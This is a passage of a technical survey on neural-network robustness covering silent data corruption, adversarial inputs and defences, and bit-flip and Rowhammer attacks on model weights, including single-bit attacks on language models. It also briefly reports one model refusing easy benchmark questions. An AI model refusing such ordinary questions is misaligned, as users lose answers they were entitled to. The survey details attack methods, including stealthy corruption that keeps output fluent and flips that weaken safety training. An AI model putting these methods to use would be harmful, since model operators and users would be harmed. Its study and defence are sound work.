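When an anomaly appears, engineers usually reload an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state, and run the same steps again. *Silent data corruption*, an online reference note, describes this as a test as well as a repair, since engineers can see whether the anomaly returns. But a faulty GPU may compute correctly on the second attempt. ByteDance engineers restarted one job ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first two runs, and the next two were normal. Later runs spiked again at different steps, which suggested a hardware fault because a software bug would usually recur at the same step.

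Restarting also leaves the faulty GPU in the cluster. ByteRobust, described in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), narrows the search by replaying the job on groups of machines. If 100 machines are arranged in a 10-by-10 grid, one set of replays tests the rows and another tests the columns. The faulty machine is where the failing row and column cross. This works only if the error occurs in both sets of replays.

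Zheng and colleagues estimated how much training would be lost to faults of different frequencies, and how much computing such replays would take. If a fault appears in 1% of attempts, engineers would lose 0.11% of a full training run and use the equivalent of 2.9% of a run to find the GPU. If it appears in 0.01% of attempts, they would have to discard ten or more corrupted checkpoints and repeat about 1.5% of the training, and finding the GPU by replay would take as much computing as 2.9 full runs. Some of the researchers' defective GPUs erred in only one replay in 100 million.

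Their system, SDCHunter, lets training resume before the faulty GPU is identified. It gives two halves of the cluster the same data and compares fingerprints of the results that pass between successive parts of the model. If the fingerprints differ, engineers remove the whole suspect group and resume training, usually within an hour. The system then replays the failed step on that group and on a healthy one, looks for the first calculation that differs, and traces it to a GPU. The comparison requires every operation to run in a fixed order, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01%.

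SDCHunter had handled 40 incidents at ByteDance by mid-2026. It starts only after something looks wrong, so it would not have found a machine like Node 10. A continuous detector such as AEGIS could detect errors earlier, while the last clean checkpoint is still recent.

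## Adversarial and corrupted inputs

A network can give a wrong answer even when its weights are correct and its hardware makes no errors. One cause is adversarial examples, which are deliberately altered inputs. Error-correcting codes and checksums do not detect them, because the network performs the computation its designers intended. Fog, blur and sensor noise can also cause wrong answers without an attacker.

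### How tiny changes add up

The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that raises the network's loss $L$ as much as possible. For an input $x$ with the correct label $y$, the problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y).$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number in the input. Image files usually store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. A common limit is $\epsilon = 8/255$, so each value may change by at most eight steps, which people hardly notice. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit 45", instead minimizes the loss for that label.

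A linear classifier might label colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which contain 3,072 colour values, as cats or dogs. It multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the products, then labels the image "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. If a photograph of a cat scores 0.5, an attacker can lower every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raise every other value by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0003, but together they lower it by 0.96, to −0.46, so the classifier labels the photograph "dog".

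Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.017. The attack moves it 55 times as far, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of values. A network can therefore tolerate sensor noise and still fail when an attacker makes changes that are no larger.

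In a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how the loss responds to each colour value. The ordinary backward pass can compute it. The fast gradient sign method moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)).$$

For the linear classifier, this one step is the best possible attack. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

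$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}), y))\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ clips each value to keep it within $\epsilon$ of the original and inside the valid range. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses ten steps with $\alpha = 2/255$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$. PGD may miss the most damaging change, so a network that withstands it could still fail under a better attack unless a proof rules that out.

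### What the attacker knows and can reach

Computing the gradient requires the network's weights. A white-box attacker has them, while a black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (Khalid, Hanif and Shafique, 2021) describes several ways to attack without the weights. If the network reports its scores, the attacker can make small changes to the input and use how the scores change to choose the next change. If it reports only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original image while the label stays wrong.

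These methods may need thousands of queries for a single PGD step if they test each of 3,072 colour values separately, although better methods need fewer. An attacker can also train a substitute on the network's answers, as in model theft, run a white-box attack on the substitute, and use the altered images on the original. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes an attack harder but does not prevent it.

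A digital attacker changes the numbers that the network receives, while a physical attacker changes the object in front of the camera. The physical change therefore has to survive different distances, angles and lighting, as well as any image processing, but the attacker need not keep every change small. The stop-sign stickers described earlier turn part of the sign black or white, far beyond a limit of 8/255. A network that resists faint changes across the whole image may have no protection against a sticker.

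Khalid and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker ignores the processing between the camera and the network. They added a filter that replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. For attacks calculated without the filter, it raised the share of images whose correct label was among the network's top five guesses from 10% to 89%. Stronger smoothing eventually lowered accuracy because it removed details the network needs. Khalid and colleagues advised attackers to include the filter in their calculations, and did not conclude that filters solve the problem.

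### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the correct label for each altered image. Aleksander Madry and colleagues formulated it in 2018 as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{w} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(f(x_i + \delta_i; w), y_i).$$

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimization is ordinary training of the weights $w$ on the images PGD produces. PGD has to generate new attacks as the weights change, because images that fooled an earlier version of the network may no longer fool it.

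With ten PGD steps, each image needs ten forward and backward passes before the one that updates the weights, so training takes about 11 times as much computation as standard training. Adversarial training also needs a lot of data. Networks often overfit during it, so their resistance to attacks on new images declines while the training loss falls. According to Huang, Chen and Lin, the most effective remedy has been to add synthetic images from diffusion models, which are image generators that learn by removing noise. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) notes that record results on CIFAR-10 used 50 million extra images. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has only 50,000 training images.

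Huang, Chen and Lin also train the classifier to produce activations similar to those of a diffusion model. They report better accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images across three datasets. The finished network runs without the diffusion model, so it is as fast as an ordinary network of the same design.

Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered inputs (clean accuracy). *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) analyses a simple problem that shows why. The correct label is either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label in, say, 95% of cases. Many weak features are each only slightly more likely to be positive when the label is +1.

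Suppose the sign of one strong feature gives the correct label 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 independent weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 when the label is +1 and −0.03 when it is −1. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but the sign of their sum gives the correct label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse the weak features' means, and the sign of their sum is then correct only 0.13% of the time. The same shift cannot change the sign of the strong feature. A classifier that has to resist this attack should therefore rely on the strong feature, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs to 95%.

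The strong feature is a poor choice against a different attacker, who can change a single feature by 2. This can turn +1 into −1 but hardly affects a sum that averages 300. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this problem can do better than guessing when its accuracy is averaged over the two attacks. The conflict is milder on real images. In most of their experiments, networks trained against several kinds of attack made 5–10 percentage points more errors on each kind than networks trained against that kind alone. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing tool, reports a worst-case gap across norms of 23.5 points, averaged over ten models.

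### Defences that hide the gradient

Some defences change the input before it reaches the network, for example by rounding each colour value to one of a few levels. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot use it to choose a direction, an effect called gradient masking. The network still gives wrong outputs for some nearby images, but a standard attack no longer finds them.

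An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If the defence rounds values, the attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass but computes the backward pass as if rounding had left the values unchanged. The resulting gradient is approximate but often good enough. Other defences randomly resize the image or add noise, so the gradient differs between runs. The attacker then averages the gradient over many runs to find a change to the image that works for most of them.

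A more elaborate defence uses a diffusion model to clean each image before classification. Huang, Chen and Lin point out that this is slow and that adaptive attacks have defeated versions that depend on randomness. They also tested a defence that classifies images from a diffusion model's activations, and its accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged over the random noise.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks. The leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness during inference, because testing them properly takes a different attack each time. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which reversed the apparent gain from MeanSparse, a 2024 method that removes small variations in the activations of an adversarially trained network. The table gives accuracy under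 attack.

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, MeanSparse seemed to help under the standard test, but the adaptive attack reduced accuracy to below that of the original network. Other defences have lost more accuracy. RobustBench reports 71.28% for one 2021 design under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when the attacker also used images prepared on the network the design was derived from. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 2%.

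Adversarial training can mask gradients too. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network for handwritten digits against three kinds of gradient attack. It seemed to resist all of them, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that did not use gradients. The automated check in *Auto-ART* detected 11 of 12 setups known to mask gradients. Faulty attack software can also make a network seem more robust than it is. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that public software libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has compared with the original code, and bugs can make these attacks weaker.

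### Where image classifiers stand

The table shows successive CIFAR-10 results on RobustBench, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The later networks are also larger, so the extra images explain only part of the improvement.

| Year | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
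| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 result is still the best on the leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no entry newer than 2024, so the lack of progress may be partly because researchers have stopped submitting networks. Even the best network fails on about a quarter of the test images under attack, when the attack is limited to changes that people barely notice.

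Results are worse on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best network scores 75.22% on clean images and 42.66% under attack, according to RobustBench. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the top network scores 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% under attack, but the attack limit is 4/255, half that used for CIFAR-100. This network also uses MeanSparse, and its score under attack comes from AutoAttack, so its true accuracy under attack is probably a little lower.

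How much clean accuracy a robust network loses depends on which networks are compared. The undefended network in the table is a WideResNet-28-10. The most robust network of that design scores 67.73% under attack and 92.16% on clean images, a loss of 2.6 points, but it trained on 20 million extra synthetic images. Bunzel compared many robust networks, including older ones, with ordinary networks of the same design and found average losses of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

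Bunzel also gives a loss of 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, a figure that includes comparisons with similar designs. That figure looks too high. For the most robust network, the stated loss implies that an ordinary network would score 95.34%, the score that Bunzel's stand-in design achieves on the much easier CIFAR-10.

Of the two WideResNet-28-10 networks, the robust one makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 3.7% of the inputs, because it is less accurate on clean inputs. A designer may still prefer it when attacks are rarer, because an attacker can time an error to do the most harm. Designers can also combine a robust network with an ordinary one, as MixedNUTS does. It scores 95.19% on clean images and 69.71% under attack, but it has to run two large networks for every image.

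### Blur, weather and changed surroundings

Rain, a dirty lens or a dim street can change pixel values by far more than 8/255, but nobody chooses these changes to cause an error. Researchers usually measure their effect with corruption benchmarks. RobustBench uses CIFAR-10-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. CIFAR-10-C applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. The score is an average over these corruptions, whereas an adversarial test searches for the worst change to each image.

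Adversarial training makes networks more robust to some corruptions and less robust to others. Huang, Chen and Lin explain that ordinary networks are often sensitive to fine detail, while adversarially trained networks rely more on broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness. Blur and pixel noise mainly affect fine detail, and fog and low contrast change the broad pattern of the image. Consistent with this, Dong Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training made networks more robust to the first kind of corruption and less robust to the second.

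Tramèr and Boneh cite cases in which making a network more resistant to small pixel changes made it more vulnerable to slight rotations and shifts. In those tests, an attacker picked the worst rotation, but a badly mounted camera could produce the same one by accident. A car's designers therefore need to test rotation, fog and adversarial changes separately.

Corruption benchmarks test a network on altered versions of familiar images, but the mix of images can also change after deployment. Suppose a road-sign classifier is right 99% of the time in clear weather and 80% of the time in snow. If 5% of the test images show snow, its measured accuracy is about 98%. In a winter when half the images show snow, its accuracy falls to 89.5%, even though the network and its accuracy in each kind of weather are unchanged. Engineers can detect this shift by comparing new inputs with the training data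 and checking a sample of answers by hand. They can then retrain the network on images from the new conditions.

### Models that read both images and text

Multimodal models take images and text together and usually answer in text. They can be attacked in much the same way as a classifier: someone with the weights can compute the gradient of the loss for a chosen sentence with respect to the pixels, and use it in PGD to make that sentence more likely. The attacker can choose from far more wrong answers than the ten or 1,000 labels of a classifier.

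These models can also be inconsistent without an attacker. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, which may differ in wording, names or layout. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, so the error rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

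OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. Its score was 92.4% when a group of four question variants counted as solved only if the model answered each variant correctly four times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0% under the same rule, partly because it sometimes refused to answer. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest came from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others.

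The nine best models solved 83–97% of the text-only groups under the strict rule, but only 64–89% of the groups with images. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 points on visual ones.

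A model that failed one variant usually solved the other three, so it rarely lacked the skill altogether. Different models often failed the same variant. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same question, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three variants together produced 11. A second model checking the first would therefore miss some of these errors.

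## Deliberate bit flips in stored weights

An attacker who can disturb a network's memory can change the weights instead of the inputs. A bit-flip attack flips a few chosen bits among the millions or billions that store the weights.

Attackers flip bits in stored weights by inducing hardware faults. Choosing which bits to flip is an optimization problem, which they solve with gradients, as they do for adversarial inputs.

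Attackers usually flip bits with Rowhammer. A computer's main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes it many times a second. Frequent access to one row of cells speeds up the leakage in neighbouring rows, and a cell that loses too much charge before its next refresh changes its value. An ordinary program can cause this by accessing its own data, even if it has no permission to change the data in the neighbouring rows.

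### How an attacker ranks the bits

The attacker looks for the change $\Delta$ to the weights that raises the loss most:

$$\max_{\Delta} L(f(x; w + \Delta), y) \quad \text{with at most } N \text{ flipped bits.}$$

This problem has the same form as the one for adversarial inputs, but it limits the number of bit flips instead of the size of the change in each colour value, because each flip takes effort to cause.

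Trying every combination is impossible. ResNet-18, an image classifier, stores its 8-bit weights in about 93 million bits, which form more than 4 × 10¹⁵ pairs. The attacker can instead estimate the effect of every flip from a single backward pass. If a flip changes a weight by $\Delta w$, the loss changes by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\Delta w.$$

Suppose a network stores the weight 0.5 as the integer 64, with a scale of 1/128. The gradient of the loss with respect to this weight is −2, so the loss rises as the weight falls. Flipping the top bit turns the weight into −0.5 and should raise the loss by 2. Flipping the next bit turns it into 0 and should raise the loss by 1. Flipping the lowest bit makes the weight slightly larger and should lower the loss by about 0.016.

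This estimate is accurate only for small changes, and flipping a top bit changes a weight a lot. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) therefore tested the best candidates directly in *Bit-Flip Attack*. Their progressive bit search finds the bit with the largest gradient in each layer, flips it, measures the loss on a small sample of images and flips it back. After trying every layer, it keeps the flip that raised the loss most, recalculates the gradients and repeats. The search needs the network's weights but not its training data. It also does not need correct labels, because it treats the undamaged network's answers as correct.

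Unlike PGD, a bit-flip attack usually cannot push a classifier's accuracy to zero. PGD tailors a change to each image, whereas the same flipped bits have to work for all of them. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) found in *DeepHammer* that a damaged network gives almost every image the same label. With ten equally common classes, that label is right 10% of the time. The attacker can also influence which label the network gives. In one test, 18 flips put 99.63% of the images in the class the researchers picked.

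### Random and chosen flips in image classifiers

An attacker can find damaging bits in floating-point networks with little searching. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) tested 19 image classifiers with 32-bit weights. In all but one, 40% to 51% of the weights contained a bit that could lower accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value when flipped alone. Every network had some weights in which a single flip removed more than 90% of its accuracy. The damaging bit was nearly always the top exponent bit, and only flips from 0 to 1 did this much damage.

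The exception was a small network in which 99% of the weights were vulnerable. Its activation function passes on negative values, whereas a ReLU would have set the huge negative ones to zero.

These figures are exact for the smallest networks, in which Hong and colleagues flipped every bit. Testing every bit of VGG16, a classifier with 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days, so for networks of that size they sampled 20,000 weights and flipped only the top exponent bit of each. In VGG16, 42% of the sampled weights were vulnerable, so a random flip has at least a 1.3% chance of hitting a dangerous bit. About 52 random flips would have an even chance of hitting at least one.

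Quantization removes this easy target. When Hong and colleagues converted a small digit classifier to 8-bit weights, they found no single flip that lowered its accuracy by a tenth. In quantized networks, the choice of bits matters far more than the number of flips. Rakin and colleagues found that 100 random flips in an 8-bit ResNet-18 lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, while a median of 13 chosen flips lowered it from 69.5% to below 0.2%. Networks with 4-bit weights failed after similar numbers of flips, so using fewer bits per weight did not clearly help.

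Rakin and colleagues suggest that an error in an early layer grows as it passes through the later ones. When they restricted the search to VGG16's first layer, 20 flips cut its accuracy on ten classes to about 10%, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 84.6%. However, Yao and colleagues ruined a similar network, VGG-11, with three flips, all in its last three layers, so an engineer cannot assume that the late layers are safe.

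Protecting the first set of bits that a search finds doesn't help much either. Yao and colleagues marked those bits as unflippable and searched again. After ten rounds, the attack was nearly as effective as before.

### From software to a real computer

On real hardware, an attacker can flip only the cells that are weak. Hong and colleagues simulated this with records of which bits Rowhammer had flipped in 12 memory set-ups. Their simulated attacker could disturb the memory of a program running VGG16 with 32-bit weights but could not choose which bits flipped. This blind attack lowered accuracy by more than a tenth in an average of 15.6 out of 25 runs for each set-up. It succeeded 24 times on the most vulnerable memory and once on the least. Only six of the 300 runs crashed the program, probably because the weights took up most of its memory.

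Yao and colleagues carried out a targeted attack on a PC with DDR3, an older type of memory. They first recorded which memory cells could flip and in which direction, then searched only among weight bits that could be placed in those cells. The attack reduced 12 networks with 8-bit weights to the accuracy of random guessing, with two to 24 bit flips. MobileNet-V2, a compact classifier, fell from 72.01% to 0.19% accuracy on ImageNet after two flips. Preparation took hours, but the attacks took less than ten minutes.

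Both teams attacked four of the same network designs and stopped at similar accuracies. The first column of numbers gives the median of five searches, and the second gives the smallest set of flips found.

| Network and dataset | Flips in software, Rakin and colleagues | Flips on a PC, Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 13 | 24 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 11 | 23 |
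| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 11 | 23 |

The physical attack needed about twice as many flips, but the memory's limits may not explain most of the gap. For ResNet-20, Yao and colleagues needed 20 flips even when they ignored those limits. Differences between the trained networks or the searches probably explain more of it.

The limits were mild because this memory was exceptionally weak, with about 600,000 flippable bits. The operating system manages memory in pages of 32,768 bits, so each position within a page had, on average, about 18 flippable cells across the memory. When the researchers kept only one in 1,000 of the known weak cells, fewer than 2% of positions had a flippable cell. The attack then failed on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 but still ruined AlexNet and VGG-11.

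Unplanned extra flips made the attack less damaging, so causing as many errors as possible would have been a poor strategy against these quantized networks.

### One flip in a language model

A single flipped bit can make a language model fail, even though language models have far more weights than image classifiers. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) attacked seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. With weights in bfloat16, one chosen flip reduced every model's accuracy to zero on both MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive sentences from negative ones.

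They did this without using enormous weights. Flipping the top exponent bit can crash the program, and a scan of the weights would easily reveal the result. Guo and colleagues therefore accepted a flip only if the new value stayed within the range of the other weights in the layer. If those run from −1 to 1, an attacker may change 0.5 to −0.5 but not to 32,768. The search gives each weight the score

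$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right| \cdot \max |\Delta w|,$$

where the maximum covers the allowed flips. This is the size of the loss change that the gradient predicts. The software then tries the 100 highest-scoring candidates on real questions. A shortcut skips weights that cannot reach the top 100, so in Qwen3-14B the search calculated scores for only 15,569 of 14.8 billion weights.

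A random flip in the 8-bit Qwen2.5-7B has about one chance in 450 million of hitting a critical bit, by the earlier estimate from Liu and Chen's tests. In the same model, Guo and colleagues found one or two bits among their top 100 candidates that could each push accuracy below the level of guessing. With bfloat16 weights, the number ranged from seven to 62, depending on the model and the test.

Integer weights gave slightly more protection. One flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests, and the other three took three, five and seven flips. Gemma's accuracy on SST-2 fell only to 43%, not far below the 50% expected from guessing. But quantized models usually keep a few parameters in a 16-bit format, and when the search could also flip bits in those, one flip was always enough. Each figure is the best of three searches and is based on 100 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

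Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores zero has probably stopped giving valid answers. The altered weight may look normal, but a user would soon notice something wrong with the output.

In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model give wrong answers in fluent text. The usual attack raises the model's loss on correct text, which also raises perplexity, the exponential of that loss, and so tends to make the output unnatural. Xu and colleagues instead looked for bit flips that make the important words of the original answer less likely, such as "Everest" in an answer about the tallest mountain. They did not target words such as prepositions, which hold sentences together, and they penalized high perplexity.

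Fifty bit flips in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 8-bit weights cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 65.7% to 7.6%, but GPT-4o's rating of how natural its answers were fell only from 66.0 to 61.1 out of 100. An earlier attack, GenBFA, can ruin a model with as few as three flips, but in the same comparison it reduced the naturalness score to zero. Disguising the damage therefore seems to take more flips, which makes the attack harder to carry out on real memory. Xu and colleagues also cite evidence that chosen flips can weaken a model's safety training.

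### Flips that carry over to related models

All these searches require a model's weights, but the attacker may not need the target model's own weights. Developers often reuse some layers of a public network and train the rest for a new task. Hong and colleagues found that when layers of an image classifier were reused this way, their vulnerable weights remained vulnerable in the new network.

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, tested the same idea on vision-language models, which combine a language model with a part that processes images. They chose bits in three public language models and flipped the same positions in nine vision-language models built on them. Each of five selection methods supplied 64 bits, which they tested one at a time. The table covers three of these methods and shows how many of the 64 flips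 removed at least half of a model's accuracy. Each cell gives the language model's result, then the range for the vision-language models built on it.

| Selection method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionBreaker, an evolutionary search | 1 / 64 | 0 / 0 | 62 / 62–63 |
| Progressive bit search | 0 / 2 | 3 / 5–6 | 44 / 33–46 |
| DNL, which uses no data | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

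The vision-language models look much more fragile than Llama did in the AttentionBreaker result, but the scoring probably explains most of the difference. Llama-2-7B answers 47.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%, so a flip that reduced it to guessing would remove 47% of its accuracy, just under half. The other 63 AttentionBreaker bits removed between 10% and 50% of Llama's accuracy. The questions about images are open-ended, so guessing rarely succeeds and a flip can remove a larger share of the accuracy.

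The results also depend heavily on the model. Wang and colleagues suspect that Gemma resists most flips because it has fewer unusually large activations. That would fit the failures Liu and Chen traced, where the faulty weights all multiplied one large activation. But progressive bit search still found a few damaging bits in Gemma, so testing with only one method could make a model look safer than it is.

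Some damaged models gave the same output, often a line break or blank space, to more than half of their inputs. An operator could watch for this without knowing the right answers, and might catch damage that an accuracy test would miss. At least 14 of the progressive-search flips in Llama made one answer dominate while removing less than 10% of the model's accuracy.

### Rowhammer on graphics cards

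The language-model studies changed the bits in software. Large models usually run on GPUs, which have their own memory, and Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to cause Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card. They used an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and found eight flips in the four memory banks they tested.

They then attacked five ImageNet classifiers with float16 weights. One flip reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, and another to 0.02%. They shifted the network's data by a random distance before each attempt, so that the weak cell fell under a different weight each time, rather than looking for the most vulnerable weight. With one of the flips, eight attempts were enough on average to find a weight whose corruption removed more than 99% of a network's accuracy.

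The attack's success depended on which bit of the weight the cell held. Two of the four flips used hit the top exponent bit. The other two hit fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. None of the eight flips lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the attack did little harm to networks in that format. The experiment physically confirmed the weakness of floating-point weights that Hong and colleagues had described, but it did not confirm attacks that carefully select bits in quantized networks or language models.

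Lin and colleagues found no flips on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory, HBM. They also assumed that ECC was off, which is the default on the A6000. Nvidia responded by advising customers to switch it on, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues measured a 3–10% slowdown on machine-learning tasks and cited a 6.5% loss of memory.

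In April 2026, *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) showed that GDDR6 was less resistant than the earlier eight flips might have suggested. The team tested 25 GPUs from two Nvidia generations, again with ECC off, and found that nearly all the RTX A6000 cards were vulnerable. Better techniques produced an average of 129 flips per memory bank, about 64 times as many as before.

Hu and colleagues also used the flips to corrupt the tables that record which program may use which part of memory. This let an ordinary program read and write all the memory of both the GPU and the host computer. An attacker with that access could overwrite any weight directly, without needing a weak cell under the right bit, and would have no reason to limit the number of changes except to avoid detection.

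### An attack through error correction

*GPUThor* (2026), from the group behind GPUHammer, tested whether the error correction (ECC) Nvidia recommended was enough to stop Rowhammer. The attack changes the pattern of memory accesses to evade the chips' built-in Rowhammer protection, and so causes many more bit flips. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that, even with ECC on, the attack gave an ordinary program full control of the host computer on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000.

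CyberInsider reports that the researchers saw 387 double-bit errors, which ECC detected but could not repair, and two triple-bit errors, which it miscorrected, causing silent data corruption. The double-bit errors were still dangerous because the GPU reacted so slowly that the attacking program could use the corrupted data first.

These counts suggest that silently changing a chosen weight remains much harder with ECC on. Only two of the 389 errors went unnoticed, and an attacker would need one of those to fall on a useful weight. Crashing the system is far easier, since the attack forced a reset about every two hours on an A6000 with ECC, which would stop any running model. Full control of the host is the greater danger to the weights, because an attacker who has it does not need a silent error in them.

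Nvidia responded with Security Notice 5873 on 21 August 2026. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), a warning to research computing centres, says that ECC did stop GPUHammer and a related attack called GPUBreach. ECC is therefore still worth switching on, but it no longer justifies letting strangers share an affected card.

### What an attacker still needs

All the Rowhammer attacks described here require the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine, and the memory attacks on a victim's network also require the two programs' data to lie close together. Cloud customers who share a GPU by taking turns may meet both conditions. Lin and colleagues point out that two Nvidia features would block their attack on another customer's network, one by dividing the GPU's memory between customers and the other by reserving whole GPUs for a single customer.

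The weights of a public model are easy to obtain. Those of a private model are harder to get, though an attacker may be able to steal them through a side channel. Attackers don't need the weights of a floating-point network, because blind bit flips work against it, but the attacks on quantized networks rely on gradients from the target model or a closely related model.

The memory must also contain enough weak cells. The table compares the physical demonstrations. The per-gigabyte figures for the first two are rough calculations from the published counts, and those for GPUThor come from TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*.

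| Demonstration | Memory | Flips per gigabyte, without ECC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | DDR3 in a PC | About 150,000 | Chosen flips ruined quantized classifiers |
| Lin and colleagues | GDDR6 on one A6000 | About 30 | Single flips ruined float16 classifiers |
| Hu and colleagues | GDDR6 on 25 GPUs | About 2,000 on the main test card | Control of the host, with ECC off |
| *GPUThor* | GDDR6 on four card models | 72,000 to 377,000 | Control of the host, with ECC on |

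In 2025, simulated attacks on language models were far ahead of what attackers could do on real hardware, because an attacker who needed to flip one of a few dozen critical bits had only a handful of weak cells to work with. GPUThor brought some graphics cards to about the same density of weak cells as the PC on which Yao and colleagues flipped chosen bits. A targeted single-bit attack on a language model now looks physically plausible on those cards when ECC is off, although the language-model studies did not attempt one.

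The evidence is much weaker for data-centre GPUs with HBM, which run many of the largest models. The A100 and its successors correct single errors inside the memory chips, which could both prevent damage and hide flips from an attacker. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests that flipped bits in HBM2, an earlier version of the A100's memory, so the lack of flips on one A100 does not prove that HBM is immune.

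## Building networks that tolerate wrong weight bits

Engineers can make a network accurate despite wrong bits in memory, instead of preventing or repairing the errors. This approach adds little or no work at runtime and can cope with error rates too high for ordinary error-correcting codes. David Stutz and colleagues tested it against accidental and deliberate bit flips in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*.

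### Saving energy by accepting errors

AI accelerators keep weights in SRAM on the chip, and reading that memory takes a large share of their energy. The energy falls roughly with the square of the supply voltage, so cutting the voltage by 16% saves about 30%. But below a certain voltage, some memory cells stop working reliably, and the bit error rate rises exponentially as the voltage drops further. Measurements of 32 SRAM arrays suggest that running a chip at a bit error rate of 1% uses about 30% less energy per memory access than running it at the lowest error-free voltage.

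Small manufacturing variations determine which cells fail, so each chip has its own pattern of faults. A cell that fails at one voltage usually fails at every lower voltage. An attacker who gains control of a chip's power management can also lower the voltage, so tolerating these errors has some value for security.

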